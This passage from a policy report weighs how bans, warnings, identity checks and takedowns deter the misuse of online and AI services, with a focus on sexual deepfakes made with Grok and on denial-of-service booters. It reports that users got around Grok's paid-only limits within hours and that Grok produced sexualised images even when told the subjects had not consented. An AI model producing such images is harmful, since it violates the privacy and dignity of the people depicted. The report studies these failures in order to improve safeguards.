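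Warnings can be sent before any harm is done, and warning an innocent user has little downside for the company.

First sanctions seem to provoke the strongest reactions, though not always good ones. On Roblox, novices were the most likely to change their behaviour after a longer suspension. On Zhihu, the extra posting and drop in quality were greatest after a first ban and had largely faded by the third. A first ban is worth explaining properly, because users learn more from it than from later ones about the rules and how the company treats people. By the third, they know what to expect and are probably much harder to influence in either direction.

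Most of the measured effects were also brief. The drop in hateful tweets lasted a week, the Roblox suspensions had most of their effect within a week, and the studies of sexual images mostly measured a single visit or session. A week's deterrence may be enough to stop somebody who would have made one picture out of curiosity, but it won't stop a man who torments his former partner for months unless the company keeps detecting him and responding. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that repeated warnings might have a longer effect, but they didn't test this, and people may learn to ignore warnings that never have consequences.

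### Why none of the studies compares motives

Platforms record which rule a person broke, but seldom why. The nearest thing to a comparison of expressive and instrumental offenders comes from Zhihu, which labels some bans as advertising and others as unfriendly behaviour. The early version of the Zhihu study grouped both as "malicious" and found that these users were especially active after a ban. But few bans carried either label, and the result depends on two very large estimates that almost cancel out, so it deserves little weight.

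The final version separates spam from harassment. According to a summary from the Mitch Daniels School of Management, short, harsh bans work better against spam, while harassment seems to need a ban combined with an explanation of the rules. This is roughly what Chambliss would have predicted, but the summary includes no figures.

The apparent difference could also come from tracking accounts instead of people. A spammer has no attachment to a particular username, so after a ban he may open another account and appear in the data to have stopped. Someone who enjoys quarrelling with the same opponents every evening has more reason to return to the account they know, where researchers can see what they do next. Studies that track accounts will therefore tend to make instrumental offenders look easier to deter than they are.

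Roblox is better placed to avoid this error because it tries to link each person's accounts. Gleason and colleagues divide their results by the number of earlier violations, not their type, but the company could run the same experiment separately on scams and on harassment. Any difference in the results might still come from the offences rather than the offenders' motives. For example, other players may report an insult within minutes and a scam only days later, and that alone would change how likely each offender was to get caught again.

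A cleaner test would compare people who do the same thing for different reasons, such as those who sell sexual deepfakes and those who make them for themselves. An AI company might identify some sellers by their high output or by advertisements elsewhere that lead back to their accounts. It could then randomly vary the sanction within each group. But sellers who produce little and don't advertise would be counted as private users, making sellers and private users look more alike than they are.

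## Identity checks: real-name laws, verified accounts and Grok's paid-only rule

In the Australian experiments, many young men turned back from a pornographic site after reading that the police could trace them. Identity checks could make that threat more believable to users of AI services. How much the checks deter people probably depends on who learns the user's name.

### Known to the company, the police or the public

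People who want to end online anonymity may want different things. They may want the company to know who a user is, so that it can recognise him if he returns after a ban. They may want the police to be able to find him. Or they may want his real name to appear beside his posts, where his colleagues and family can see it.

A service can achieve one of these without the others. If a man shows a company his passport and then posts under a nickname, the company knows who wrote the posts but his colleagues don't. The police may easily find a user who has never shown an identity document, because the service has his phone number and internet address. A woman who signs a petition as Anna Schmidt has given a name publicly, but perhaps nobody has checked that it is hers.

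The consequences for the user also depend on who knows his identity. A company can close his account and refuse him another, the police can have him prosecuted, and he can lose his job or friends if the public finds out. American sex-offender registers suggest that this difference matters, since identifying offenders only to the police and identifying them to everyone seem to have had opposite effects.

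### South Korea's real-name law

From 2007, South Korea required its largest websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment, usually with a national registration number. Two years later it extended the rule to all sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day. Commenters could still use nicknames, so other readers generally couldn't tell who they were, but the site knew and the police could find out.

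*Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho, Kim and Acquisti, 2012) compared comments from before and after the law took effect. Swearing and other abusive language fell overall, by as much as 30 per cent. It fell most among light users, who posted only one or two comments, and hardly changed among the heaviest commenters. People rarely insult strangers for money, so this is some evidence that traceability restrains expressive misconduct among people who aren't very committed to it.

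Some of the ruder light users may also have stopped commenting. That would still have spared their targets, but the law would then have put people off speaking, perhaps including some who had nothing abusive to say. The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, found a smaller fall in abuse. Malicious comments went from 13.9 to 13.0 per cent of the total, a relative fall of about 6 per cent. The two results may differ because the regulator and the researchers counted different things as abuse.

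The law also exposed users to data theft, a risk for any company that stores passport scans. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two popular Korean services. The following year the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down as a violation of free speech. It saw no evidence that illegal posts had meaningfully decreased, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites, which the law didn't reach. The law may still have had a small effect, but a court needs more than that to justify restricting everyone who comments.

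### People who attack under their own names

Some people are happy to be abusive in public. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) studied 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on a German website, where commenters could choose whether to show their names. Those who did were more aggressive than those who didn't. The researchers argue that people who join an online attack on a politician or a company often believe they are defending a moral standard and want others to see them do it, and that an accusation carries more weight with a name attached. In the simple model, such people have a large R, the gain from being identified.

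This doesn't show that forcing people to use their names would make them more aggressive. The commenters chose whether to use their names, and those with the mildest opinions may also have been the most private. People who make sexual deepfakes also have much less reason to expect public approval. A man who thinks his former partner deserves punishment may feel as righteous as any petitioner, but he probably wouldn't want his employer to know he had made a deepfake of her.

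In 2021, after England lost the Euro 2020 football final on penalties, Twitter users racially abused three Black players who had missed. Twitter reported that 99 per cent of the accounts it permanently suspended over abuse during the tournament had identifiable owners, and concluded that verifying users' identities would probably not have prevented the abuse.

The figure is hard to interpret because Twitter didn't explain what it meant by "identifiable". If it meant that the company had a phone number or an email address, nearly all users may have been identifiable, whether or not they posted abuse. The data on suspended accounts also leaves out people who wanted to post abuse but didn't because Twitter had their details. At most, the figure shows that many people will post racist abuse from an account that can be traced to them, perhaps because they don't think about it or don't expect anyone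 to trace it.

They were often right about that. Britain's football policing unit judged 207 posts about the final to be criminal. By early August it had traced 34 of them to accounts in the UK and 123 to accounts abroad, and the police had arrested 11 people. British police can do little with a name if the person lives in a country that won't act on it.

### Grok and the paid-only rule

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, provided a large, unplanned test of whether requiring payment details deters misuse. Users of X, Musk's social network, can mention @Grok in a public conversation, and it replies publicly. They can also use Grok privately within X or through a separate app and website. In late December 2025, X added a button that let people edit any picture on the site, including pictures other people had posted of themselves.

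Sexualised images of real people soon appeared in large numbers. The researcher Genevieve Oh found that @Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one 24-hour period (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). The five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children.

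Hardly any of these people can have been motivated by money. They posted their requests publicly under their own usernames, often beneath the woman's photograph. Some were probably showing off, some wanted to humiliate her, and many seem to have joined in because others were doing it.

On 9 January 2026, @Grok began telling users that image generation was "currently limited to paying subscribers". A subscription cost $8 a month. X later called the rule an "extra layer of protection", according to The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). Kapoor's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026) says the rule was meant to prevent abuse by anonymous users. According to TechSpot, the assumption was that subscribers won't make anything they shouldn't because X has their full details and credit card information.

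xAI had already reasoned along similar lines. In a privacy assessment of Grok, it said that limiting what people could do without logging in would make it more likely that any abuse came from a "verifiable" account, which xAI could then shut out. This is mostly an argument about incapacitation. It also depends on somebody at xAI noticing the abuse and closing the account.

### Why payment details might not deter anyone

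Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that people can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods. This is a good objection for fraudsters and professional sellers, who are used to paying with other people's cards. It is less convincing for a man who wants to make a fake nude image of a colleague, because he will probably use his own card. Identity checks may therefore be one of the few accountability measures that work better against casual expressive misuse than against misuse for money.

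Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, objected that many of the accounts that had turned pictures from her profile into sexual images were already verified. These users had presumably given X their payment details before the rule existed, and doing so hadn't stopped them. She also complained that the rule left victims to report offenders and the police to track them down.

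Others objected to charging for the tool. The British government called the change "insulting" to victims because it turned making unlawful images into a premium service. Lawfare contrasts Musk's response with Google's. After an embarrassing failure, Google switched off image generation in its Gemini model until it had a fix.

X had limited image generation to subscribers before. When Grok got its first image tool in August 2024, only paying users could use it, and they still flooded the site with offensive pictures of politicians and celebrities, according to The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content*. But the tool had few safeguards, many of those pictures may not have broken any rule, and people who don't expect to be punished have no reason to hide their names.

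The same problem probably weakened the rule in 2026. In the simple model, payment details raise only the chance of attribution. Suppose X detects 40 per cent of abusive requests but sanctions only 1 per cent of the users it identifies. Raising the chance of attribution from 50 to 90 per cent would then raise the risk of a sanction per request from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 280, which is still unlikely to worry users.

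Those numbers are invented, but X's users had little reason to expect enforcement. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, when tens of millions of people were using it. X says it suspended users who repeatedly or egregiously broke its rules and reported some to the police, but it apparently didn't say how many.

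An $8 fee could also reduce misuse because idly curious people won't pay it, even if they don't mind X knowing their names. As with ElevenLabs's $1 fee, it would be hard to tell whether the price or the fear of being identified had deterred people.

### Gaps in the rule and the technical limits

People found ways around the paid-only rule within hours, Tech Brew reports. The simplest was to click the new "Edit image" button instead of asking @Grok. Free users could also still make images in the separate Grok app. Subscribers could keep making images in public, according to 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit*.

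xAI was also changing what Grok would agree to make. The table follows the account that the companies gave to Canada's privacy regulator, which dates the paid-only rule to 8 January, a day earlier than most news reports.

| Way of using Grok | Who sees the images | Paid-only rule | Block on sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| @Grok account on X | Everyone who can see the conversation | 8 January | 8 January |
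| Grok within X | People with a link | Not covered on 8 January | 14 January |
| Separate app and website | People with a link | Not covered on 8 January, partly covered by June | 14 January |

On 14 January, X announced that @Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would stop all users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where that was illegal.

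These limits also failed to block all such edits. Matthews (2026) reports in *The Washington Times* that the newspaper found free users could still edit pictures through the button the next day, and that journalists at The Verge could still produce "nudified" ones. A researcher at AI Forensics, a French non-profit, could still use the separate website to edit a picture of a real person to show them in a bikini. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters investigation in which Grok made sexualised images of people even when users told it that the subjects hadn't consented.

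The number of sexualised images seems to have dropped in January. AI Forensics examined more than 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January, and over half showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share was close to 10 per cent. The fall came after the paid-only rule and before the wider technical limits, but the rule may not have caused it. xAI dates its first block on @Grok to the same day as the rule, X was also removing content and suspending users, and the trend may have been fading anyway.

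X could easily have separated the effects of the two measures by introducing the paid-only rule a week earlier in some countries than in others. It understandably put more priority on dealing with a scandal that was threatening to get it banned.

### What regulators have found

The fullest official account so far is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (June 2026). The Commissioner concluded that X and xAI had broken PIPEDA, Canada's privacy law for businesses, by using people's personal information to make sexual deepfakes without valid consent and for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. The companies disagreed, arguing that the users who requested the deepfakes were mainly responsible.

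X told the Commissioner in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Commissioner wasn't satisfied, partly because X didn't give the starting number. Half of 6,700 images an hour, for example, would still be more than 3,000 an hour. X's figure also combines the effects of the paid-only rule, the technical blocks, better classifiers and suspensions. xAI gave no figures for its separate app and website.

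The Commissioner also criticised the companies for taking more than ten days to introduce technical measures after they learned of the problem on 28 December. He recommended that they suspend Grok's image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to annual outside audits and quarterly reports with statistics on how well the safeguards perform. Those reports could eventually show whether misuse is falling, but they probably won't explain the reason for any change.

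xAI has meanwhile extended the paid-only approach. It told the Commissioner that it had stopped free users from making images and videos in the main image section of its own app and website, and limited how much they could make in the chat section.

Other regulators have yet to reach a conclusion. Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January and planned to run its own tests of Grok in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert. It narrowed the case in October, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) makes no finding yet on whether X failed to protect people from illegal images. The European Commission has been investigating since January, and Vergnolle was still waiting for an outcome in early December. These cases concern what the companies owed the public, so even a damning verdict might provide very little evidence about whether subscribers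 worried about X having their card details.

### Misuse after both measures

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) measured what people were still making some weeks later. From 19 February to 27 March, the researchers used ten accounts to check @Grok's public replies at random times each day, collecting about 60,000 conversations daily. @Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of the conversations collected, and the researchers could still retrieve the images from 50,041 of those.

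An AI model picked out 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got one. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05 per cent of the image conversations. The figure is 2.94 per cent without the 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The true figure could be somewhat different, because one person made the final decisions and people don't always agree about what counts as intimate.

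The paid-only rule was in force throughout, so X should have had payment details for all 839 users who made these requests, and they made them in public. Neither fear of being identified by the company nor the technical limits stopped them.

Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before January, so they can't say whether misuse rose, fell or stayed the same. The gap between their 3 per cent and AI Forensics' figure of more than half doesn't show that the measures almost solved the problem, because the two studies counted different things. AI Forensics counted any image of a person in minimal clothing, which could include invented people, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases in which someone explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person.

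The study also covers only public conversations, so a man who became nervous about X knowing his name would disappear from the data whether he stopped or moved to the private version of Grok or another company's tool.

The data also don't record why people did it, though the targets give some hints. About 81 per cent appeared to be women. Billie Eilish and Sydney Sweeney were the most common named targets, with 28 conversations each, but Donald Trump came next with 20, and Musk was also near the top. Some of these users presumably wanted ridicule more than arousal. Around 23 per cent of the targets seemed to be private individuals, but the AI model that sorted them was right only about half the time.

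### How much could bans have prevented?

Of the 839 users, 170 made 857 requests, or 56.2 per cent of the total, and the nine most active made 309 of those. The remaining 669 users each appeared in the sample once. These figures allow a rough calculation of what would have happened if X had stopped every user after the first request that the researchers found.

| Users | Number | Cases | Cases after each user's first |
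|---|---|---|---|
| Appeared once | 669 | 669 | 0 |
| Appeared more than once, outside the top nine | 161 | 548 | 387 |
| Nine most active | 9 | 309 | 300 |
| Total | 839 | 1,526 | 687 |

X would have prevented at most 687 cases, or 45 per cent. It couldn't have prevented the other 839 this way, because each was the first sign in the sample that the user was making such images. Preventing those would take something that acts before or during the first request, such as a warning, a general fear of punishment or a model that refuses.

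The nine most active users account for 300 of the 687, so banning them could have prevented almost a fifth of all the cases. They are probably hard to deter, since each made, on average, more than 30 requests that the researchers happened to see. But a ban can work without deterring them, provided they can't get back in.

Banned users might well get back in. On Roblox, a longer suspension reduced reoffending by only about a third while it was in force, apparently because people switched accounts. If bans on X cut later cases by a third, they would have prevented 229 cases, or 15 per cent. X may do better than Roblox, since a returning user would have to buy another subscription and X could refuse a card it had already banned. Payment details might therefore be more useful for keeping banned users out than for deterring misuse.

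The 45 per cent figure probably underestimates what an instant ban could achieve. Fontana and colleagues saw only some of each user's requests, so many people who appeared once had probably offended more often. Suppose that 100 people each make ten images. Banning each person after the first would prevent 900 of the 1,000 images, or 90 per cent. Researchers who saw a random tenth of the images would typically find 100 images from about 65 people, and would calculate that bans could have prevented only 35 of the 100. Some users may also have made their first images in December or January, before the study began. Anyone who used two accounts would count as two people, which also hides repeat offending.

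Other features of the sample suggest the opposite. Each time the researchers checked, they collected about twenty of the most recent conversations, which could include several requests that one person had made in quick succession. A user who makes five images in ten minutes looks like a persistent offender, but he would finish before any human reviewed them. Fontana and colleagues don't report how long people waited between requests, so it isn't clear how many of the 687 cases a ban that took a day to impose would have prevented.

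X could act faster by letting software ban people automatically, but it would make more mistakes. The human reviewer rejected 1,117 of the 2,643 conversations that the AI model had flagged (42 per cent). Some of those may have been failed attempts that still broke the rules, but others were probably innocent. Automatically blocking the image, or pausing the account for an hour while somebody checks, would do much less harm to an innocent subscriber than an automatic ban, and would still interrupt a man making five images in ten minutes.

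## Before-and-after studies: where users go when they are shut out

When X bans a man for making sexual images with Grok, it can't tell whether he has stopped or moved to another company's tool, so researchers also have to measure misuse elsewhere.

### What a displacement study has to measure

A displacement study needs to measure how much misuse fell at the service that shut people out and how much it rose elsewhere as a result. The difference is the net change. Suppose a website where people post 1,000 sexual deepfakes a week closes. If people then post 400 more a week on other sites than they otherwise would have, 40 per cent of the activity has moved and the closure prevents 600 posts a week. If they post 1,200 more, perhaps because the other sites are livelier, the closure adds 200 posts a week.

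The rise in activity elsewhere is the hardest part to measure. Researchers have to estimate how much people would have posted on other sites anyway. They may not know all the places to look, and they don't count the images people make on their own computers.

Criminologists have mostly studied displacement in physical places, where it tends to be partial. In 2009 Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier in a particular setting, such as better locks or street lighting. Crime seemed to have moved in 26 per cent of the 574 checks for displacement that the evaluations allowed, and the benefit seemed to have spread beyond the measure's target in 27 per cent. Where crime did move, the increase was usually smaller than the original reduction. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises treating these percentages as a general guide, because the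 reviewers recorded only whether results were consistent with displacement. Displacement also seems to be uncommon when the police concentrate on larger areas.

There is good reason to expect more displacement online than in burglary. A burglar who moves to another street has to travel there, find out who is at home and learn where the police patrol, while someone who wants a sexual deepfake can just open another website. But he still has to know where to go, trust what he finds there and want the image enough to bother, so someone who was only mildly curious may give up.

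### After MrDeepFakes closed

MrDeepFakes, for years one of the best-known websites for sexual deepfakes, grew by taking in users whom Reddit had shut out. In February 2018, Reddit banned r/deepfakes, which had more than 90,000 subscribers. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, report that many of its members moved to MrDeepFakes, which opened about a week after the ban.

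MrDeepFakes announced its closure on 5 May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn its service. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had already indicated he would sign. Nobody has confirmed that the vote caused the closure. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, by Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, treats the two events as a single shock and examines what happened next on three other sites. One is 4chan, and the paper calls the others Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors to them.

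The researchers couldn't observe what people would have posted without the shock, so they estimated it with a method called synthetic control. Each site has a section where people share or request sexual deepfakes and other sections for other kinds of pornography. For each deepfake section, the researchers looked for the weighted mix of other sections that best matched its weekly activity over the previous six months. They assumed that the deepfake section would have kept matching this mix without the shock, so any gap that opened after 28 April is their estimate of the effect.

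To judge whether a gap was unusual, the researchers repeated the calculation for the other sections, as if each had been the target of the shock. On Website A, the deepfake section deviated from its forecast more sharply than any of the 26 others tested, which would happen by chance about once in 27 times. The table gives the average weekly gaps over the 23 weeks after the vote. A newly active contributor is someone who hadn't posted in the previous two months.

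| Section | Extra posts a week | Extra newly active contributors a week | Odds of so sharp a break by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 | 111 | 1 in 27 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Unknown, because users are anonymous | 1 in 10 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | 103 | 11 | About 1 in 50 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | 17 | No reliable estimate | About 1 in 2 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | 65 fewer | No reliable estimate | About 1 in 6 |

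The 4chan result is weaker than its size suggests. The test compared only ten sections, so 1 in 10 is the strongest result it could have given. On Website B, the researchers found no clear change in posts labelled as fakes or celebrities. Users there choose their own labels, so some may have started posting the same pictures under a different one.

Most of this activity was probably expressive. Of the 1,000 opening posts the researchers read in the 4chan section, 86 per cent asked for a sexual deepfake. Posters often described the target as a girlfriend, wife, co-worker or classmate, and others made the images, apparently without pay. Neither the prospect of a federal law nor the loss of a famous website seems to have deterred them.

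It is less clear that they came from MrDeepFakes. The study didn't measure the fall in activity there, so it can't give a net change, but a rough comparison is possible. Over about seven years, 1,880 people contributed 48,734 posts to MrDeepFakes, or around 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many posts a week. It also gained about 2,560 newly active contributors in 23 weeks, though some people may have been counted twice. Even if every MrDeepFakes contributor had moved to Website A, that wouldn't explain the whole increase. Some of the new contributors may previously have only looked at other people's images, but much of the growth probably had another cause. For example, tools for making deepfakes were getting better and easier to use, which would have increased posting in the deepfake sections without affecting the sections used to predict it.

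The timing also casts doubt on whether the closure of MrDeepFakes caused the growth, because posting on Website A began to exceed its forecast in mid-March, while MrDeepFakes was still open. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required websites to assess their risks by 16 March. When they moved the start of the shock back to that date, Website A still exceeded its forecast by an average of 763 posts and 103 contributors a week, almost the same gap as before. This shows that the growth was real but doesn't establish its cause. On 4chan, an incident had taken the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April, so the comparison between its sections also reflected how quickly each one recovered.

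The study tests how users respond to a new law with little visible enforcement behind it. The Act gave websites until May 2026 to set up a system for removing images, and the data end in September 2025. The researchers saw no evidence that any of the three sites was taking deepfakes down. Website A, whose domain and hosting records point to Belize, seems to ignore removal requests. American prosecutors have since brought cases under the Act, including those against Strahler and the two men charged in May 2026, but the data end too early to show whether those cases deterred anyone. Nobody banned the people posting on these sites either, and a user who is warned personally might react very differently from one who reads that Congress has passed a bill.

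People motivated by money also move to other sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research on two laws against sex trafficking that the US Congress passed in 2018. Two large websites for sex advertisements closed within weeks, but within months the number of advertisements had increased and more people were visiting sites outside US jurisdiction.

### People who lose their account or community

Studies of social networks can sometimes follow individual users. In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 communities, largely over hate speech, in the "Great Ban". *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) tracked 16,540 regular members of 15 of the largest banned communities. Over the next seven months, 15.6 per cent of them posted nothing anywhere on Reddit, compared with about 2 per cent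 of users from communities that stayed open. Those who left had been more abusive than those who remained.

Among those who stayed, abusive language fell by about 4 per cent on average, but 5 per cent of users became much more abusive. Cima and colleagues think this group resented the ban, which fits Sherman's defiance theory. The group did little damage, because most of its members didn't post more than before and other users didn't reward their abuse.

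Reddit closed the communities but didn't ban every member, so closing them was a milder sanction than taking away accounts. The researchers presume that the people who left went to other sites, but didn't track them. Some may instead have lost interest or returned to Reddit under new names.

Some banned users go to Gab, a social network with little moderation. Ali, Saeed and colleagues matched Gab accounts with suspended Twitter and Reddit accounts that seemed to belong to the same people, in *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (2021). Of those suspended from Twitter, 59 per cent had opened their Gab account after they were last active on Twitter. For Reddit the figure was 76 per cent.

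The researchers started with people who had Gab accounts, so these figures aren't the proportions of all banned users who moved there. Suppose Reddit bans 10,000 people and 200 of them have Gab accounts, including 150 who joined after the ban. This method would give a figure of 75 per cent, although only 1.5 per cent of the banned users had moved. The study shows that some people join Gab after a ban, but not how common this is. It also misses anyone who chose a new username to avoid recognition, as a man who makes sexual deepfakes might.

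The people who did move posted more often on Gab than they had on their old network. Former Reddit users also became more abusive. Among former Twitter users, about 60 per cent became slightly less abusive and 20 per cent became much more abusive. "You can't just ban these people and say, 'Hey, it worked,'" Jeremy Blackburn, one of the researchers, told Binghamton University. But the people who moved lost most of their audience. The average user in the study had 7,764 followers on Twitter and 167 on Gab.

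Losing an audience ought to matter most to people who offend for status. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that both temporary and permanent bans reduced the attention influencers received across the internet, not just on the site that banned them. Someone who posts sexual deepfakes for admirers may therefore lose a good deal of attention when a social network bans him, even if he immediately moves to another.

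Larger waves of bans may make moving easier, because people can move together. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, several large platforms banned thousands of accounts. A team including Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University found a sustained increase in engagement with Gab afterwards. When Parler, a similar network, went offline that month, its users became more active on other fringe sites, and their total activity on such sites didn't fall. These users had reason to move as a group because they wanted the company of people who shared their politics. That reason doesn't apply to a man who wants a fake picture of his neighbour, since he doesn't need other users to move with him.

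### Sellers and customers of online attacks

The market for denial-of-service attacks is a closer match in motive. These attacks flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Businesses called booters sell them, typically for $10 to $20 a month. The operators want money, but many of their customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam. Cheating may help them win a game, but few can be making a living this way.

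In December 2022, in an operation involving police in several countries, the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest booters, and the authorities arrested seven people they suspected of running such services. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that 25 of the 48 came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. The other 23 didn't return. Two of their operators openly gave up and tried to sell their websites or find freelance work, while the others left quietly.

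The booters that returned had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than before. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back, typically within two days. Many of the operators who were easily discouraged had already quit by then, so this doesn't necessarily mean that seizures had stopped working on the average operator.

Customers lost their suppliers but mostly weren't punished. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent after the first seizures, then recovered within about six weeks. The second round of seizures had no clear effect. The first fall may also be partly seasonal, since attacks often decline around Christmas.

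Nearly half the operators left the market, but demand for attacks seems to have survived almost intact. Chambliss would have expected this, since the operators' motive was instrumental. However, the operators also faced prison and the loss of their business, while customers lost at most the rest of a cheap subscription. This difference in sanctions could explain the result by itself. A recovery in attacks also doesn't mean every customer came back. After the first seizures, Vu and colleagues saw signs of a smaller, more committed group of users, who could have kept the number of attacks high while casual users dropped out.

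Many customers had somewhere else to go. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited one seized booter also visited at least one other seized booter. Two large booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, stayed open throughout. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the same researchers, describes the typical customer as young and fairly inexperienced, partly because only about 2 per cent of visits came through a service that hides the visitor's address.

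Earlier operations followed a similar pattern. Collier, Thomas and colleagues estimate in *Booting the Booters* that an FBI operation in December 2018, which included three arrests, reduced attacks by about a third for ten weeks. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) describes one booter whose address was seized in that operation and whose new address was among the world's million most popular websites three days later.

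After police took down a booter called Webstresser in April 2018, attacks worldwide fell by about 21 per cent for three weeks, but attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks. Collier and colleagues think these were reprisals against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. This looks like defiance, since nobody earns money by attacking the Dutch police.

Making booters harder to find or pay for may have discouraged the more casual customers. In October 2016 HackForums, a large forum for hackers, closed the section where booters advertised. The booters stayed online, but attacks fell by about 30 per cent for 13 weeks. Arrests around the same time may have contributed. Collier and colleagues also cite a study of vDOS, a large booter that lost the use of PayPal. Only 11 per cent of the customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin. Some of the others may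 have found another booter, but vDOS seems to have lost most of its PayPal customers over a fairly small inconvenience.

### Warning people who are looking for a booter

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency also tried to deter customers by paying Google to show adverts to people in the UK who searched for booters. The adverts warned that denial-of-service attacks are illegal.

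Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, because people tend to attack others in their own country. Attacks rose in both countries during 2017. While the adverts ran, attacks levelled off in Britain but kept rising in the United States. With attacks in each country set to 100 in June 2016, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8.

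The campaign, which cost only a few thousand pounds, didn't shut down any booters, so users moving to another booter can't easily explain the result. The result suggests that many people with a largely expressive motive will hold back if someone tells them, at the right moment, that they are about to commit a crime. The Australian experiments with fake pornography adverts support the same conclusion, but they measured clicks, whereas this study measured attacks.

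Still, this evidence comes from one advertising campaign in one country. A British court had sentenced a teenager over vDOS just before the adverts began, though Collier and colleagues estimate that this reduced attacks on British targets for only about three weeks. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed short-term effects, according to Vu and colleagues. British attacks also began to grow again a couple of months after the campaign ended, so people seem to need reminding, as the hateful Twitter users did.

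During the 2022 operation, the National Crime Agency also ran fake booters, which showed a warning to anyone who registered. The sites attracted about 7,000 visits in two months before interest faded. They could have had a wider effect by making customers wonder whether the next booter they tried belonged to the police. Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest on HackForums than researchers had seen five years earlier, though few posts expressed it.

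In an operation across 21 countries, police also sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to customers they had identified from booters' records, according to Particle.news' *Global Police Seize 53 DDoS‑For‑Hire Domains in Operation PowerOFF*. If the police had chosen the recipients at random from a longer list, researchers could have compared what people who were and weren't warned did next. That would test deterrence better than worldwide attack totals, which may not fall if new customers replace those who stop.

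### Nudification services and models at home

Someone who loses his account with a mainstream AI company has several substitutes, so the ban inconveniences him no more than switching to the easiest one would. For most people the easiest is probably a nudification service, a website or app that turns ordinary photographs into sexual images. Ding and colleagues say that users need no technical skill and can get a result within minutes from something like a yearbook photo. DeepNude, an early app of this kind, had more than 95,000 active users in the 2010s, when the results were much less realistic. These services now make up an industry worth many millions of dollars.

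An open-weight model takes more effort to set up, but nobody can ban the person who runs it. *Deepfakes on Demand* closely examined 2,000 deepfake models and found that 96 per cent depicted women. The people depicted in the wider collection ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. A man who wants images of an actress can therefore probably find a model already made. A model of his colleague is unlikely to exist, so he would have to make one himself or use a nudification service. Making one is quick for someone with a powerful computer and some knowledge.

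When a site removes deepfake models, people restore only some of them elsewhere. After Civitai's ban, users moved about a seventh as many of these models to Hugging Face as *Deepfakes on Demand* had counted, mostly on Civitai. The two studies counted differently, but together they suggest that most of the models didn't reappear on Hugging Face. The ban probably reduced use by less than these counts suggest, because people presumably saved the most popular models first, and anyone who had already downloaded one could go on using it.

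Nudification services are easier to disrupt because they depend on other companies to host their websites, process payments, and bring in customers through search engines, app stores and adverts. Ding and colleagues count 11 kinds of technology that support the making and spread of sexual deepfakes, and argue that when action targets single apps or models, others take their place. Some vDOS customers wouldn't switch to Bitcoin, which suggests that blocking payments could deter many casual users. Committed users may adapt, as Civitai itself did by accepting cryptocurrency after it lost its card processor.

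Sellers probably move to new tools more readily than people who want a single image. A seller can spread the effort of learning a tool over hundreds of sales, and may already use several. Someone acting out of curiosity or anger has less reason to learn one, but may not need to if a nudification service makes the image for him. If sellers do move more readily, account bans will displace them more than casual users, although those who move may also lose customers, as the booters did.

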